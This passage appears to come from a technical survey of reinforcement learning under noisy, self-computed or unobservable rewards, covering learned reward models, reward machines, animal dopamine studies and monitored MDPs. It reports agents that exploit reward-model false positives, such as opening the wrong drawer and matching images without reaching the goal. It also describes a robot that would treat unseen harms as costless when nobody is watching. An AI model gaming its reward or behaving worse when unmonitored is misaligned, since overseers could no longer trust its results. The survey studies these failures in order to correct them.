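In three simulated tasks, the method did nearly as well as one that computed reward from the true state. The other methods failed at one of these tasks, pushing a rope of 15 links into a given shape. They judged success by a learned measure of similarity between images, and the robot found images that scored well without reaching the goal. A physical Sawyer arm also learned to reach given positions using the exact-match reward. Each experiment used only two random seeds, so small differences between methods are unreliable.

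The claim that there are no false positives also assumes that each image can come from only one true state. This assumption fails whenever the parcel robot's arm hides the bin.

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about vision-language models, which can judge from images whether an agent has followed a written instruction. If the model rewards a step that the agent has not completed, the agent appears closer to its goal than it is, because it will have to go back and complete the step. In this analysis, false positives raise the upper limit on one source of error, while false negatives do not change it.

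More recent theory suggests that the asymmetry is not general. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, studied language models that learn from automatically checked answers. The training algorithm compares several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose that the checker accepts a fixed share of correct answers, the true positive rate (TPR), and a fixed share of wrong ones, the false positive rate (FPR). The result then depends on the sign of

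$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

If $J$ is positive, the model eventually stops giving wrong answers, and the checker's errors mainly affect how long this takes. If $J$ is zero, the model learns nothing, and if $J$ is negative, wrong answers replace correct ones. Rad and colleagues trained a small language model to write Python programs and deliberately corrupted its rewards. Its accuracy rose when $J$ was positive and fell when $J$ was negative.

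A false positive rate of 10% lowers $J$ by as much as a false negative rate of 10%, but which error slows learning more depends on the stage of training. In the model, learning speed is proportional to $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. When only 1% of answers are correct, learning is about 3.3 times as fast with 10% false negatives as with 10% false positives. When 99% are correct, it is faster with the false positives. Errors about the more common outcome therefore slow learning more. This fits Lin's robot arm, which fails at almost every step when it starts to learn.

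Errors can also matter because of what the robot does next. In the systems that *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) tested, a planner gives a robot short commands, and a success detector decides when to move on to the next one. The detector does not supply a training reward. Corrupting 10% of its judgements did not reduce performance. At higher rates, false positives reduced it severely and false negatives only moderately. After a false positive, the planner moves on with the command unfinished, but after a false negative, the detector checks again a moment later. However, the researchers made the errors at each check independent, and they note that a real detector may keep missing the same success for a long time.

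### False positives that favour one behaviour

The parcel robot learns to use the rim even though its camera has a $J$ of $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$, which should be plenty. The formula assumes that the camera is equally likely to mistake any failure for a success, but the camera accepts 10% of ordinary failures and all rim placements.

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with a learned reward model. They trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using reward from Robometer, a model that estimates from eight video frames the probability that the robot has carried out its instruction. In some failed attempts, the arm opened the upper drawer instead. For comparison, they trained other copies of the robot with reward based on the simulator's own record of whether the task was complete.

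| | Middle drawer opened | Wrong drawer opened instead |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Change after training on Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| Change after training on the true state | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

The 1.6-point increase is within the margin of error. Robometer's results would look fine to an engineer who tracked only the success rate, because that rate went up.

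Robometer also passes the usual accuracy test. Given one random success and one random failure, it scores the success higher 85% of the time. This figure is high because most failures are easy to recognise. When the failure is an attempt that opened the wrong drawer, Robometer scores the success higher only 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

Luo and colleagues explain that training makes an outcome more frequent if it scores higher than the outcomes it replaces, even if real success scores higher still. Suppose that the parcel robot drops 50% of its parcels on the floor, puts 30% in the bin and leaves 20% on the rim. If training doubles the weight of the two outcomes that look like a delivery, the bin and the rim, the proportions become 50 to 60 to 40. The bin's share rises from 30% to 40%, and the rim's from 20% to 27%.

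This explanation can be used to make predictions before training, since it requires only the scores of the untrained robot's attempts. The researchers tested it on a different task, in which the robot had to stack a cube of a given colour that sat next to a decoy. They tried three arrangements of the cubes and predicted that Robometer would encourage stacking the decoy in just one. After training, the robot stacked the decoy 69% of the time in that arrangement, up from 20%, and the other two showed no such increase.

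The drawer result also held on a physical arm, with 120 trials for each kind of training. The arm opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials before training, 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on the true state.

Other reward models share this weakness. *Robometer* (2026), the paper that introduced the Robometer model, reports that the competing model RoboReward often gave the maximum score to a robot handling the wrong object. Luo and colleagues found that training on RoboReward also increased both successes and wrong-drawer errors.

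Their remedy was to edit the video before scoring it, putting every object that the instruction does not mention back in its starting position. An open upper drawer then looks untouched and earns no reward. With this change, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer openings by only 1.9. The training took place in simulation, where a program can easily redraw a scene, which is not an option with a real camera in a warehouse. The remedy also deals only with failures that involve the wrong object, so it would not help with a parcel on the rim, because that is the right parcel.

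### Confidence and dopamine

Animals also have to act on unclear sensations, and their dopamine neurons seem to take the uncertainty into account. In *Midbrain Dopamine Neurons Signal Belief in Choice Accuracy during a Perceptual Decision*, Lak, Nomoto and colleagues (2017) recorded these neurons in monkeys while the monkeys judged which way moving dots were drifting. The task was harder when fewer dots moved together.

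The researchers compared the recordings with a reinforcement learning model that holds a belief about the direction of the dots. The model uses this belief to compute its *confidence*, the probability that its choice is correct. Only a correct choice earns a reward, so the expected reward is the confidence multiplied by the size of the reward. The model uses this expected reward, again calculated under a belief, as its prediction.

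The neurons' responses followed the model. They varied with the monkey's accuracy from trial to trial and appeared before the monkey began to make its choice. When the researchers changed the size of the reward, the responses reflected both the size and the monkey's confidence of getting it. *Dopaminergic computations for perceptual decisions*, a review by Liebana, Fritsche and Lak (2024), reports that some neurons in this task tracked uncertainty and others tracked reward size, so the product of reward size and confidence may not be present in every neuron.

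The review covers similar experiments in several species. When stimuli were equally clear, dopamine responses were lower before wrong choices than before correct ones, which suggests that they reflect what the animal perceived rather than what was on the screen. When the reward arrives, the response is larger if the animal was less confident. An animal that was 95% confident of a reward of 1 is surprised by only 0.05 when it comes, while one that was 55% confident is surprised by 0.45. A reward after a hard decision should therefore teach the animal more, and it seems to. After such a reward, animals lean towards the choice that was just rewarded, especially if the next stimulus is also unclear.

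Lak, Okun and colleagues (2020), in *Dopaminergic and Prefrontal Basis of Learning from Sensory Confidence and Reward Value*, found signals in mice that matched confidence multiplied by learned value. Liebana and colleagues report that manipulating the mice's dopamine neurons during the stimulus did not affect the upcoming choice, but manipulating them after the outcome shifted later choices. However, other researchers changed the current decision in mice judging sounds by manipulating dopamine connections to one part of the brain. Dopamine may therefore mainly support learning in these tasks, but that is probably not its only role.

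These animals used their beliefs to predict a reward, and the experimenters' apparatus then delivered it or did not, which corrected the prediction. The animals did not have to decide whether they had earned the reward. A parcel robot that rewards itself according to its belief also makes a prediction, but it receives no such correction.

### Reward as evidence about the hidden state

Animals seem to treat a reward as evidence, much as the parcel robot can infer from its supervisor's reward where an unseen parcel landed. Babayan, Uchida and Gershman (2018), in *Belief state representation in the dopamine system*, gave 11 mice the same odour before every drop of sugar water. The drops were either 1 or 10 microlitres, and their size stayed the same within each block of five trials. A tone marked the start of each block but did not reveal the size, so a mouse had to taste the first drop to find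 out.

After thousands of trials, the researchers occasionally used drops of intermediate size. A mouse that believes there are only two kinds of block should infer from a first drop of 2 microlitres that the block is small, and expect about 1 next time. A second drop of 2 is then better than expected. A first drop of 8 suggests a large block, so a second drop of 8 is worse than expected. A learner that kept only one average for the odour would always respond more positively to 8 than to 2.

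On the first trial of a block, dopamine activity rose steadily with the size of the drop, but on the second trial it no longer did. A model reproduced this pattern only when it included beliefs. As predicted, the mice also licked more in anticipation of the smaller intermediate drops, and less in anticipation of the larger ones, on the third trial than on the second. *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes*, a 2025 commentary in *Nature Neuroscience*, describes newer experiments by Qian, Burrell and colleagues in which dopamine responses also followed prediction errors based on beliefs.

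*Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* (Qü, Tai and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which a missing reward was informative too. Mice chose between two ports. One gave water 75% of the time and the other never did, and the ports swapped roles without warning after 7 to 23 rewards. A mouse that is 90% sure of the left port and gets nothing there should lower its belief to 69%. After a second failure it should lower it to 36% (ignoring the chance of a swap in between) and try the other port. The real mice took about 2.4 trials on average to switch. Models that updated a belief by Bayes' rule fitted both their choices and their dopamine release better than models that did not. If a mouse could reward itself for every visit to the left port, it would never notice the swap.

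The parcel robot can use its supervisor's rewards in the same way if it treats them as part of its observations. Suppose it has placed a parcel carefully and the camera reports nothing, so its belief that the parcel was delivered is 0.31. If the supervisor has a bin scanner, a reward raises the belief to 1 and the lack of one lowers it to 0. A reward from a fallible trainer, who rewards 95% of successes and 5% of failures, would still raise the belief to 0.89, provided the trainer's mistakes are unrelated to the camera's.

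A reward that the robot computes from its own belief is not evidence of this kind. If the robot reached a belief of 0.97 after one camera report and then treated its own reward as a second report of the same quality, its belief would rise to 0.997, although it had learned nothing new.

The lack of outside evidence also makes it hard for the robot to get its models right. The robot could reject the rim placement only because its belief included the facts that such placements fail and that the camera is wrong about them. It cannot learn these facts from the camera, however many parcels it places, because the camera would report success every time both if rim placements always worked and it was always right, and if they never worked and it was always wrong. A single reading from the bin scanner after a rim placement would show which is true.

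## Rewards that depend on a sequence of events

The parcel robot earns its reward for a single event, and one well-timed picture can show whether it happened. Other rewards depend on a sequence of events. Suppose a mining robot has to dig up gold and carry it to a depot. Its position at the depot does not show whether it has earned a reward, because that depends on what it dug up earlier. To judge such a task, a robot has to keep a record of its progress, and one wrong entry can cause errors in everything it later records or judges.

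### Reward machines and labelling functions

A *reward machine* is a finite-state machine that pays reward when specified events happen in a specified order. Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018. Each state of the machine stands for a stage of the task. If the events $\sigma$ happen in stage $u$, the rule $\delta_u(u, \sigma)$ gives the next stage and $\delta_r(u, \sigma)$ gives the reward. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, use the gold task as their running example:

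| Stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gold yet | Robot digs up gold | Has gold | 0 |
| No gold yet | Robot reaches the depot | End | 0 |
| Has gold | Robot reaches the depot | End | 1 |

The machine contains only the names of events, so something else has to determine when they happen. This is the job of the *labelling function*, $\mathcal{L}(s, a, s')$. It takes the state before an action, the action, and the state afterwards, and returns the set of events that occurred. At each step the machine uses this set to pay the reward and move to the next stage:

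$$\sigma_t = \mathcal{L}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), \qquad r_t = \delta_r(u_t, \sigma_t), \qquad u_{t+1} = \delta_u(u_t, \sigma_t)$$

A robot that knows its true state and its stage in the task needs no other memory. For example, it digs while it has no gold and drives to the depot once it has some. The learning algorithm can also use the reward machine's division of the task into parts, which can greatly reduce the amount of experience needed.

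Most research on reward machines assumes that the agent always has the correct labels. Li and colleagues drop this assumption. Their robot moves on a grid with gold in the four cells along the right-hand edge. Two other cells contain iron pyrite, a worthless mineral that the robot cannot reliably tell from gold. The robot always knows its position, but it has only an estimate of the probability that each cell contains gold. This estimate is 0.6 for one pyrite cell and 0.3 for the other.

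During training, the agent receives the ground-truth reward, which a simulator could compute with the true labelling function. The deployed agent receives neither rewards nor true labels, so it has to infer from its observations which stage of the task it has reached. In this set-up, mistaken labels therefore corrupt the record of progress that the policy uses to choose actions, but not the training reward.

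### Committing to the likeliest event

The simplest way to keep the record is *thresholding*, which treats an event as certain if its probability is at least 50% and ignores it otherwise. A robot that digs in the cell with a 0.6 probability of gold records that it has gold and heads for the depot, even if it has dug up pyrite. The record doesn't include the uncertainty, and each later stage builds on the error.

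*Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper by largely the same team, gives a more worrying example. A simulated car has to drive through a junction to collect a package and then drive home. It earns 1 for collecting the package and 1 for getting home, but if it ran a red light on the way, it gets −1 at home instead. The car has only a forward-facing camera, so it doesn't see the light if it reverses through the junction.

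The light is red about 36% of the time, so a blind crossing is probably legal, and thresholding records no violation. After one blind crossing, getting home is worth $0.64 - 0.36 = 0.28$ on average, compared with 1 for a car that waited for green. After two blind crossings at unrelated times, thresholding still records no violation, even though the chance of at least one is $1 - 0.64^2 = 0.59$.

### Updating as if errors were independent

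A natural improvement is to keep a probability for each stage instead of a single guess. Write $\tilde{u}_t(u)$ for the probability of stage $u$ at time $t$, and $P_t(\sigma)$ for the detector's probability that the events $\sigma$ have just happened. *Independent updating* goes through every combination of earlier stage and possible events, and adds up the probabilities of those that lead to stage $u$:

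$$\tilde{u}_{t+1}(u) = \sum_{u', \sigma} \mathbf{1}[\delta_u(u', \sigma) = u]\; \tilde{u}_t(u')\, P_t(\sigma)$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A blind crossing now leaves a 36% probability of a violation in the record, so the car can learn to avoid blind crossings.

In the gold task, however, the same formula overestimates the probability of having gold when the robot digs in the same cell more than once. One dig in the 0.3 cell gives a probability of 30%, which is correct given what the robot knows. A second dig raises the figure to 51%, and $k$ digs raise it to $1 - 0.7^k$, or 83% after five. The formula treats each dig as an independent draw, but the cell either contains gold or it does not, and digging again cannot change that.

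A household robot shows the same mistake without doing anything at all. It has to make sure that three chores, such as washing the dishes, are done. Each chore has a 1/3 chance of being done from the start, but the robot cannot see which ones until it enters the kitchen. While it waits outside, independent updating gives it a fresh 1/3 chance at every step that the dishes are clean. After $t$ steps it believes that they were washed with probability

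$$1 - \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^t$$

which is 0.87 after five steps. The right answer stays at 1/3. For all three chores together, the robot's belief after five steps is about 0.65, and the right answer is 1/27, or 0.04.

Here the robot's belief rises at every step although the robot has observed nothing relevant. A belief that follows Bayes' rule with a correct model cannot drift like this, because new observations leave it unchanged on average. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the robot got no reward for waiting, since the training reward came from the true state. If the robot had instead rewarded itself for each rise in its belief, five idle steps would have given it about 65% of the reward for a clean kitchen.

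Independent updating also cannot correct an earlier belief when new evidence contradicts it. Suppose the mining robot digs in the cell it gives a 0.3 chance of holding gold, then tests the mineral and finds that it is pyrite. Its belief that it has gold should fall to zero. But the reward machine has no transition from "has gold" back to "no gold yet", so the belief stays at 0.3 or higher.

### Predicting progress directly

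The remaining option is to estimate the stage from the whole history, without identifying individual events. Li and colleagues train a recurrent neural network, which has a memory of earlier inputs, to output a probability for each stage, using recorded episodes labelled with the true stage at each moment. Because the network processes whole histories, it can learn that a second dig in the same cell adds nothing, or that waiting outside a kitchen does not clean it.

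For the gold task, independent updating was enough without a network, as long as it counted only the first dig in each cell. This rule works on a small grid, where the robot can tell that it has returned to exactly the same place. A robot with a camera may never receive exactly the same image twice, so it would have to learn which situations share an error.

Two theorems support direct prediction. One shows that, with an ideal detector, all three methods can track the stage correctly if the agent sees the true state, but only direct prediction can always give the right probabilities if part of the state is hidden. Thresholding cannot express a 50% chance, and independent updating cannot lower a belief when later evidence contradicts it.

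The other theorem, from Li and colleagues' 2022 paper, is that training the predictor and the policy together yields the best possible policy if every possible history occurs in training, both networks are large enough, and training finds the best settings for each. No real training run guarantees these conditions, so the theorem mainly shows that the method has no built-in flaw like those of the other two.

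### When true labels would change the best behaviour

Li and colleagues also prove three results that hold whichever method the agent uses. First, the problem is an ordinary POMDP whose hidden state consists of the true state of the world and the true stage of the task. Uncertainty about an event matters only because it makes the agent uncertain about which stage the task has reached.

Replacing the event detector therefore never changes the best possible behaviour. A detector computes its output from observations the agent already has, so an ideal learner could do without it. In practice, a detector can make the best behaviour much easier to learn if it is good, or harder if it is bad.

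The last result is about an agent that also sees the true labels after each action. If it already sees the true state, the labels do not change the best behaviour. The mining robot knows its position exactly and the gold never moves, so the best policy simply goes to a cell that contains gold. A lamp that lit up for real gold would tell that policy nothing. (A robot that had not yet found the policy would benefit a great deal from the lamp.)

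If part of the state is hidden, true labels can change the best behaviour. For example, suppose an agent is placed at random in one of two rooms that look identical. Each room has the same two buttons, but a different one gives a reward of 1. Without labels, the agent can only guess and is right half the time. If a label reveals the room after the first press, the agent can be right every time from then on.

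### What the agents learned to do

Li and colleagues tested the three methods on the gold task, the traffic light, the kitchen, and Colour Matching. In Colour Matching, a simulated robot car has to touch the pillar of the colour named in an instruction and then enter a portal. The colours vary among 18 possibilities, and the car receives a penalty of 0.2 for touching a wrong pillar.

For every task except the gold one, they recorded 2,000 episodes of random behaviour, labelled them with the true events and stages, and used them to train the detectors and the progress predictor. They compared the methods with an agent that was always told the true stage, and with one that had a memory but no reward machine. These are the behaviours that emerged:

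| Task | Thresholding | Independent updating | Direct prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | Digs up pyrite nearby and heads for the depot | Digs again and again in the same cells | Digs in several different cells, then heads for the depot |
| Traffic light | Reverses through the junction, even on red | Faces the light and waits for green | Faces the light and waits for green |
| Kitchen | Enters and does the chores | Wanders about outside | Enters and does the chores |
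| Colour Matching | Learns the task | Learns the task | Learns the task |

The results are learning curves, averaged over eight runs in the three larger tasks. The agent using direct prediction learned about as quickly as the agent with the true stage and reached a similar final score in all four tasks. The agent with only a memory made little progress in any of them, though in principle it could have learned the best policy.

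Thresholding succeeded in the kitchen by luck. Each chore had a 1/3 chance of being done already, so the method recorded all three as not done. This record was often wrong, but it led the robot to enter the kitchen, where it could observe which chores were done. If the chance had been 2/3, the method would have recorded all three as done before the robot went in.

In Colour Matching, it was unclear whether the car had touched a pillar when it was at the edge of the distance that counted as touching. The car could remove the doubt by driving closer, so even a poor record did little harm. When the researchers tested the records on randomly generated journeys, which did not avoid doubtful cases, only direct prediction was accurate.

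In a more controlled version of the gold experiment in the 2022 paper, Li and colleagues gradually increased the errors in the robot's estimates. Thresholding tolerated small errors but failed as soon as the estimate for a square crossed to the wrong side of 50%. Independent updating did poorly overall, usually because the robot had learned to dig repeatedly in one square. The version that counted only the first dig was much more robust.

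Event detectors are becoming easier to obtain. In 2024, Li and colleagues showed GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, pictures of the traffic-light task and asked it what colour cell the car was in. Without any training on the task, it was nearly as useful as a detector trained for it. However, it could label only single moments. Thresholding and independent updating can use such labels, but a progress predictor has to learn the stages of one particular task, and some of those stages may hardly ever occur in the recorded episodes.

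### Learning the reward machine from noisy sensors

All these agents start with a correct, hand-written reward machine. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) presents Prob-IRM, a method that also learns the machine, using error-prone sensors.

One of their tasks is to fetch coffee and take it to an office on a grid of 108 cells, two of which have coffee machines. Suppose that the coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not there is coffee. When it fires, Bayes' rule gives the probability of real coffee as

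$$\frac{0.99 \times \frac{2}{108}}{0.99 \times \frac{2}{108} + 0.01 \times \frac{106}{108}} \approx 0.65$$

Coffee is so rare on this grid that false alarms make up about a third of all alarms, even with a very good sensor.

Prob-IRM uses these probabilities as follows:

1. At the end of an episode, it draws ten possible sequences of events. An event with a probability of 0.65 appears in about 65% of such draws.
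2. A supervisor has signalled whether the episode reached its goal, ended in failure or was still incomplete, and each sequence inherits this verdict.
3. A logic program looks for a simple reward machine that gives the right verdict on most of the sequences. It pays a penalty for each one it gets wrong, so it can ignore an unlikely sequence and does not have to invent extra stages to explain a sensor error.
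4. The agent learns to act with this machine, keeping a belief about its stage by independent updating.
5. If the agent's final beliefs disagree too much with the supervisor's verdicts, the program searches for a better machine.

Unlike Li and colleagues' agents, this one trains on reward that it computes from its own belief. Write $\tilde{u}_t(\text{goal})$ and $\tilde{u}_t(\text{fail})$ for its probabilities of having succeeded and of having failed. The reward is the rise in the first minus the rise in the second:

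$$\tilde{r}_t = \big[\tilde{u}_{t+1}(\text{goal}) - \tilde{u}_t(\text{goal})\big] - \big[\tilde{u}_{t+1}(\text{fail}) - \tilde{u}_t(\text{fail})\big]$$

The agent also receives a bonus when it believes it has moved to a stage closer to the goal. Without the bonus or discounting, the rewards in an episode add up to the agent's final belief that it succeeded minus its final belief that it failed (apart from any belief it started with). The supervisor's verdict only shows when the reward machine needs replacing, and is not part of this sum.

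Parac and colleagues tested the method on three errands in the grid office and three tasks in WaterWorld, where the agent steers a ball and has to touch moving balls of particular colours. In the main experiments, only the sensor for the first event in a task was noisy, except in the errand with coffee and mail, where both of those sensors were noisy. They set the noise so that a sensor's report was right 100%, 90% or 80% of the time. They compared the method with ISA, an earlier method that learns a reward machine but treats every sensor report as true, and with a recurrent network that has no reward machine.

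| Task | Prob-IRM | ISA | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee to office | Succeeds at all noise levels | Succeeds only without noise | Fails |
| Coffee and mail to office | Succeeds at all noise levels | Succeeds only without noise | Fails |
| Visit four places in order | Succeeds at 100% and 90%, less reliable at 80% | Succeeds only without noise | Fails |
| Touch three colours in order | Succeeds at all noise levels | Much worse with noise | Learns slowly |
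| Touch three colours, partly in order | Succeeds at all noise levels | Much worse with noise | Learns slowly |
| Touch four colours in order | Succeeds at all noise levels | Fails even without noise | Fails |

Prob-IRM mostly performed as well as an agent given a correct, hand-written reward machine, though it often took longer to learn. ISA failed with four colours and no noise because its search for a reward machine ran out of time, so this failure provides little evidence about sensors.

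Longer sequences are harder. With reports that were right 80% of the time, agents did well when they had to visit up to three places, began to struggle at four and mostly failed at five. If each event has an 80% chance of being recorded correctly, the whole record is correct 51% of the time for three events but only 33% of the time for five, so the logic program has fewer correct examples to learn from as sequences get longer.

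Prob-IRM uses independent updating, so it has the same problem with correlated errors. If the agent stays in the coffee cell and the sensor keeps firing, its belief that it has coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then to 0.96, although by the method's own account it has learned nothing new about the cell. Parac and colleagues acknowledge this but say it had little practical effect in their experiments. That may be because the simulated sensors had the same error rate everywhere. A pyrite cell always looks like gold, but no cell in these experiments looked like coffee every time, so the agent had no reliable way to convince itself wrongly that it had coffee. In a harder test, they replaced these sensors with trained classifiers, and the agent fell short of the best performance even when it had the correct machine.

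Another test suggests that the problem can be harmful. When all the relevant sensors in the coffee task were noisy, small probabilities of "coffee" and "office" built up at every step until the agent could believe it had finished, which ended the episode early. The learned machine, whose structure made the belief in success grow more slowly, did better here than the correct one.

A learned reward machine can also leave out a necessary step. If the only way into the office leads past the coffee machine, every successful record contains both events, and the simplest reward machine that fits the records gives reward for reaching the office alone. This does no harm until someone opens a second door, which lets the agent earn the reward without passing the coffee machine.

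### What each method still has to be told

Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues (*Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies*, 2022) had already tried to learn a reward machine with imperfect sensors. Their agent keeps a belief about what is in each location, so looking at the same place again refines an existing estimate instead of counting as another chance for the event to occur. They prove that the agent eventually learns a correct machine and a successful policy if its guesses about events become right more often than wrong and its episodes are long enough. But the agent needs a finite list of locations and must receive the true reward at every step.

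These methods all require someone to list the events that might matter. Beyond that, they differ in what they need:

| Method | Reward machine | Event detection | Outside information in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholding | Written in advance | A yes-or-no detector | True reward at every step |
| Independent updating | Written in advance | A detector that gives probabilities | True reward at every step |
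| Direct prediction | Written in advance | No separate detector required | True reward at every step, and the true stage throughout many recorded episodes |
| Verginis and colleagues | Learned | Sensors with known error rates | True reward at every step |
| Prob-IRM | Learned | Sensors with known error rates, and how common each event is | Whether each episode has ended and whether it succeeded |

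Prob-IRM requires the least of its supervisor, who does not have to inspect every load of ore or know how the robot got it. Parac and colleagues consider this requirement reasonable when a person can accurately assess whether the task is complete. Someone at the mining robot's depot could test each delivery, but the car's supervisor would need a camera at the junction to know whether the car had run a red light several minutes earlier.

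Direct prediction needs the most outside information, and needs it again for every new task. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) presents a way to reduce this requirement. Its agent learns the meaning of individual event names from a small set of recorded trajectories. It then combines these meanings according to the rules of whichever reward machine it is given, which also provides frequent intermediate rewards on tasks the agent has not seen before.

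Reward machines have also become easier to write. In *ARM-FM* (2025), one large pretrained model drafts a reward machine from a description of the task, another criticises the draft, and a person can check the result. But the machine still comes with a labelling function, so a mining robot that used it would have to tell gold from pyrite.

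## Rewards the agent cannot always see

Prob-IRM requires less from its supervisor than the other methods for learning reward machines, but someone still has to report whether each episode succeeded. If a warehouse supervisor goes home at six, a robot that moves parcels overnight gets no such reports, even though a correct delivery at midnight is worth as much as one at noon.

In this situation, the robot earns ground-truth reward at every step but only sometimes receives a reward signal. It has to decide how to act without a signal and when getting one is worth the effort.

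### Paying to see a reward

In *active reinforcement learning*, the agent decides at each step whether to pay to see its reward. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) gives the example of a medical trial in which the treatments are cheap but a doctor's assessment of the result costs £5,000 per patient. If two treatments still look almost equal after 200 patients, the next assessment may not be worth the money.

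Write $c$ for the cost of asking, and let $i_t$ be 1 if the agent asks at step $t$ and 0 if it does not. The agent tries to maximise

$$\sum_{t} \big[ R(s_t, a_t) - c\, i_t \big]$$

The rewards that it never saw count in full. An agent that does something harmful without asking loses the reward and doesn't know it.

Suppose that all parcels of one kind belong in the same bin, either A or B, and the parcel robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B. A correct delivery earns 1 and a wrong one earns nothing. The robot can give up 2 units of reward to have someone check one delivery, which reveals the right bin. Without the check, it should always use bin A, for an average of 0.6 per parcel. With the check, it earns 1 per parcel afterward, a gain of 0.4. Over $n$ later parcels the gain is $0.4n$, so the check is worthwhile if $0.4n > 2$, or when more than five parcels remain. With 100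 parcels remaining, the robot ends up 38 units better off on average.

If the check is right only 90% of the time, so are the robot's later deliveries. The gain per parcel falls to 0.3, and the robot needs at least seven later parcels to make up for the check. A single check that is right 60% of the time doesn't help, because a result of A leaves the robot's choice unchanged and a result of B makes the two bins equally likely. But if two such checks with unrelated errors both point to B, the robot should switch. Using both checks raises its success rate from 0.60 to 0.648, which makes up for the 4 units of reward lost by checking after 84 parcels.

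Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) warn in *Active Reinforcement Learning* that an agent that values each question separately tends to stop asking too early, because one more answer seldom changes its decision. The agent has to consider what it could learn from a series of questions.

They also show that in the simplest problems, where the agent repeatedly picks from a fixed set of options, the best strategy is to ask for a while and then never again. If asking isn't worth the cost now, the agent will know no more at the next step and will have less time left to use the answer. For larger problems they suggest asking about an action $a$ in state $s$ roughly this many times:

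$$N(s, a) = \frac{k \cdot E \cdot \text{VOI}}{c}$$

Here $E$ is the number of episodes left, VOI is the value per episode of knowing the reward, and $k$ sets how readily the agent asks. With $k = 1$, a VOI of 0.4 and a cost of 2, the formula gives more than one question when more than five episodes remain, as in the bins example.

Some rewards are not worth asking about. If every delivery starts with the robot leaving its dock, the reward for leaving cannot affect any choice. Schulze and Evans compare two simple mazes. In one, the path forks only near the end, so the agent should ask only about the rewards at the fork. In the other, the path forks at the start, so every reward along both branches can affect the decision.

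Ordinary learning methods have trouble with this problem because asking always subtracts $c$ from the agent's reward and never improves the action it accompanies. A method like Q-learning, which compares actions by the reward that follows them, therefore learns not to ask. Optimism, the common strategy of assuming that untried actions are good until experience shows otherwise, also fails, because an agent that plans as if its assumptions were true has no reason to ask. Schulze and Evans instead had their agent simulate possible futures, including how its beliefs would change after each answer. Their method was near-optimal on small problems, and on larger ones it did better than Q-learning with added rules about when to ask.

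Krueger and colleagues' own experiments were less decisive. Estimating the value of each answer helped in a maze with many unavoidable states, but in a chain of ten states with a reward only at the end, an agent that never asked did remarkably well when questions carried a high penalty.

### Environment and monitor

A real robot often can't buy an answer on the spot. It may have to find the supervisor first, or carry the parcel to a bin with a working scanner. In 2024 Simone Parisi and colleagues introduced the *monitored Markov decision process*, or Mon-MDP, to cover such cases. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, describe it as two linked processes:

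- The *environment* is an ordinary MDP, with states $s^E$, actions $a^E$ and rewards $r^E$.
- The *monitor* determines what the agent sees of those rewards. It has its own states $s^M$ (the supervisor is in or out), actions $a^M$ (call the supervisor) and rewards $r^M$ (usually a cost for the supervisor's time).

The agent sees both states. In place of the environment reward it receives a *proxy reward*:

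$$\hat{r}^E_t \sim \mathcal{M}(r^E_t, s^M_t, a^M_t)$$

The proxy reward is either a number or the symbol $\bot$, which means "unobservable reward". The agent's goal is still to maximise the discounted sum of $r^E_t + r^M_t$, so $r^E_t$ counts regardless of what the monitor shows the agent.

Active reinforcement learning is the special case of a Mon-MDP in which a single action always reveals the reward, for a fixed penalty. The agent in a Mon-MDP sees the state but may not receive its rewards, whereas in a standard POMDP only the state is hidden. At night, the parcel robot cannot see the state and may not receive its rewards.

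### Why an unseen reward is not zero

Most learning programs expect a number at every step, so an engineer might be tempted to replace $\bot$ with 0. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, tested this on a simulated robot that waters eight plants on a 10-by-10 grid. Watering a dry plant earns 1, watering a wet one costs 1, and spilling water on the floor costs 0.2. At any step the robot can pay 0.2 to see its reward. The choices then look like this:

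| Action | What it is really worth | What the robot records if $\bot$ counts as 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Water a dry plant and ask | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Water a dry plant without asking | 1 | 0 |
| Water a wet plant and ask | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Water a wet plant without asking | −1 | 0 |

In these records, good work earns a reward only when someone confirms it, and overwatering carries no penalty when nobody is looking. The robot in the experiment learned to keep asking at every step indefinitely. A warehouse robot with the same rule might learn that crushing parcels is acceptable after hours, when nobody is monitoring it.

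Discarding every step with an unseen reward also failed. The robot then learned only from steps where it had asked, and it kept asking whenever it watered a plant.

The method that worked learned a *reward model* from the rewards the robot saw and used it to fill in the ones it did not see. The model's prediction $\hat{R}(s^E, a^E)$ depends only on the environment, not on the monitor, so overwatering a plant counts as equally bad whether or not anyone is watching. With this model, the robot soon stopped asking and came close to the best possible return. All three methods used the same type of neural network, and each result is an average over ten training runs.

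For small problems, in which the model can be a table of average rewards, Parisi and colleagues cite a proof that the agent eventually learns the best policy. The proof requires that the agent can reach every combination of states and actions, and that every environment reward is visible under some condition. The monitor must also be *truthful*, meaning it shows either the true reward or nothing. A trainer who misjudges what happened does not meet this last requirement.

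### The button in the corridor

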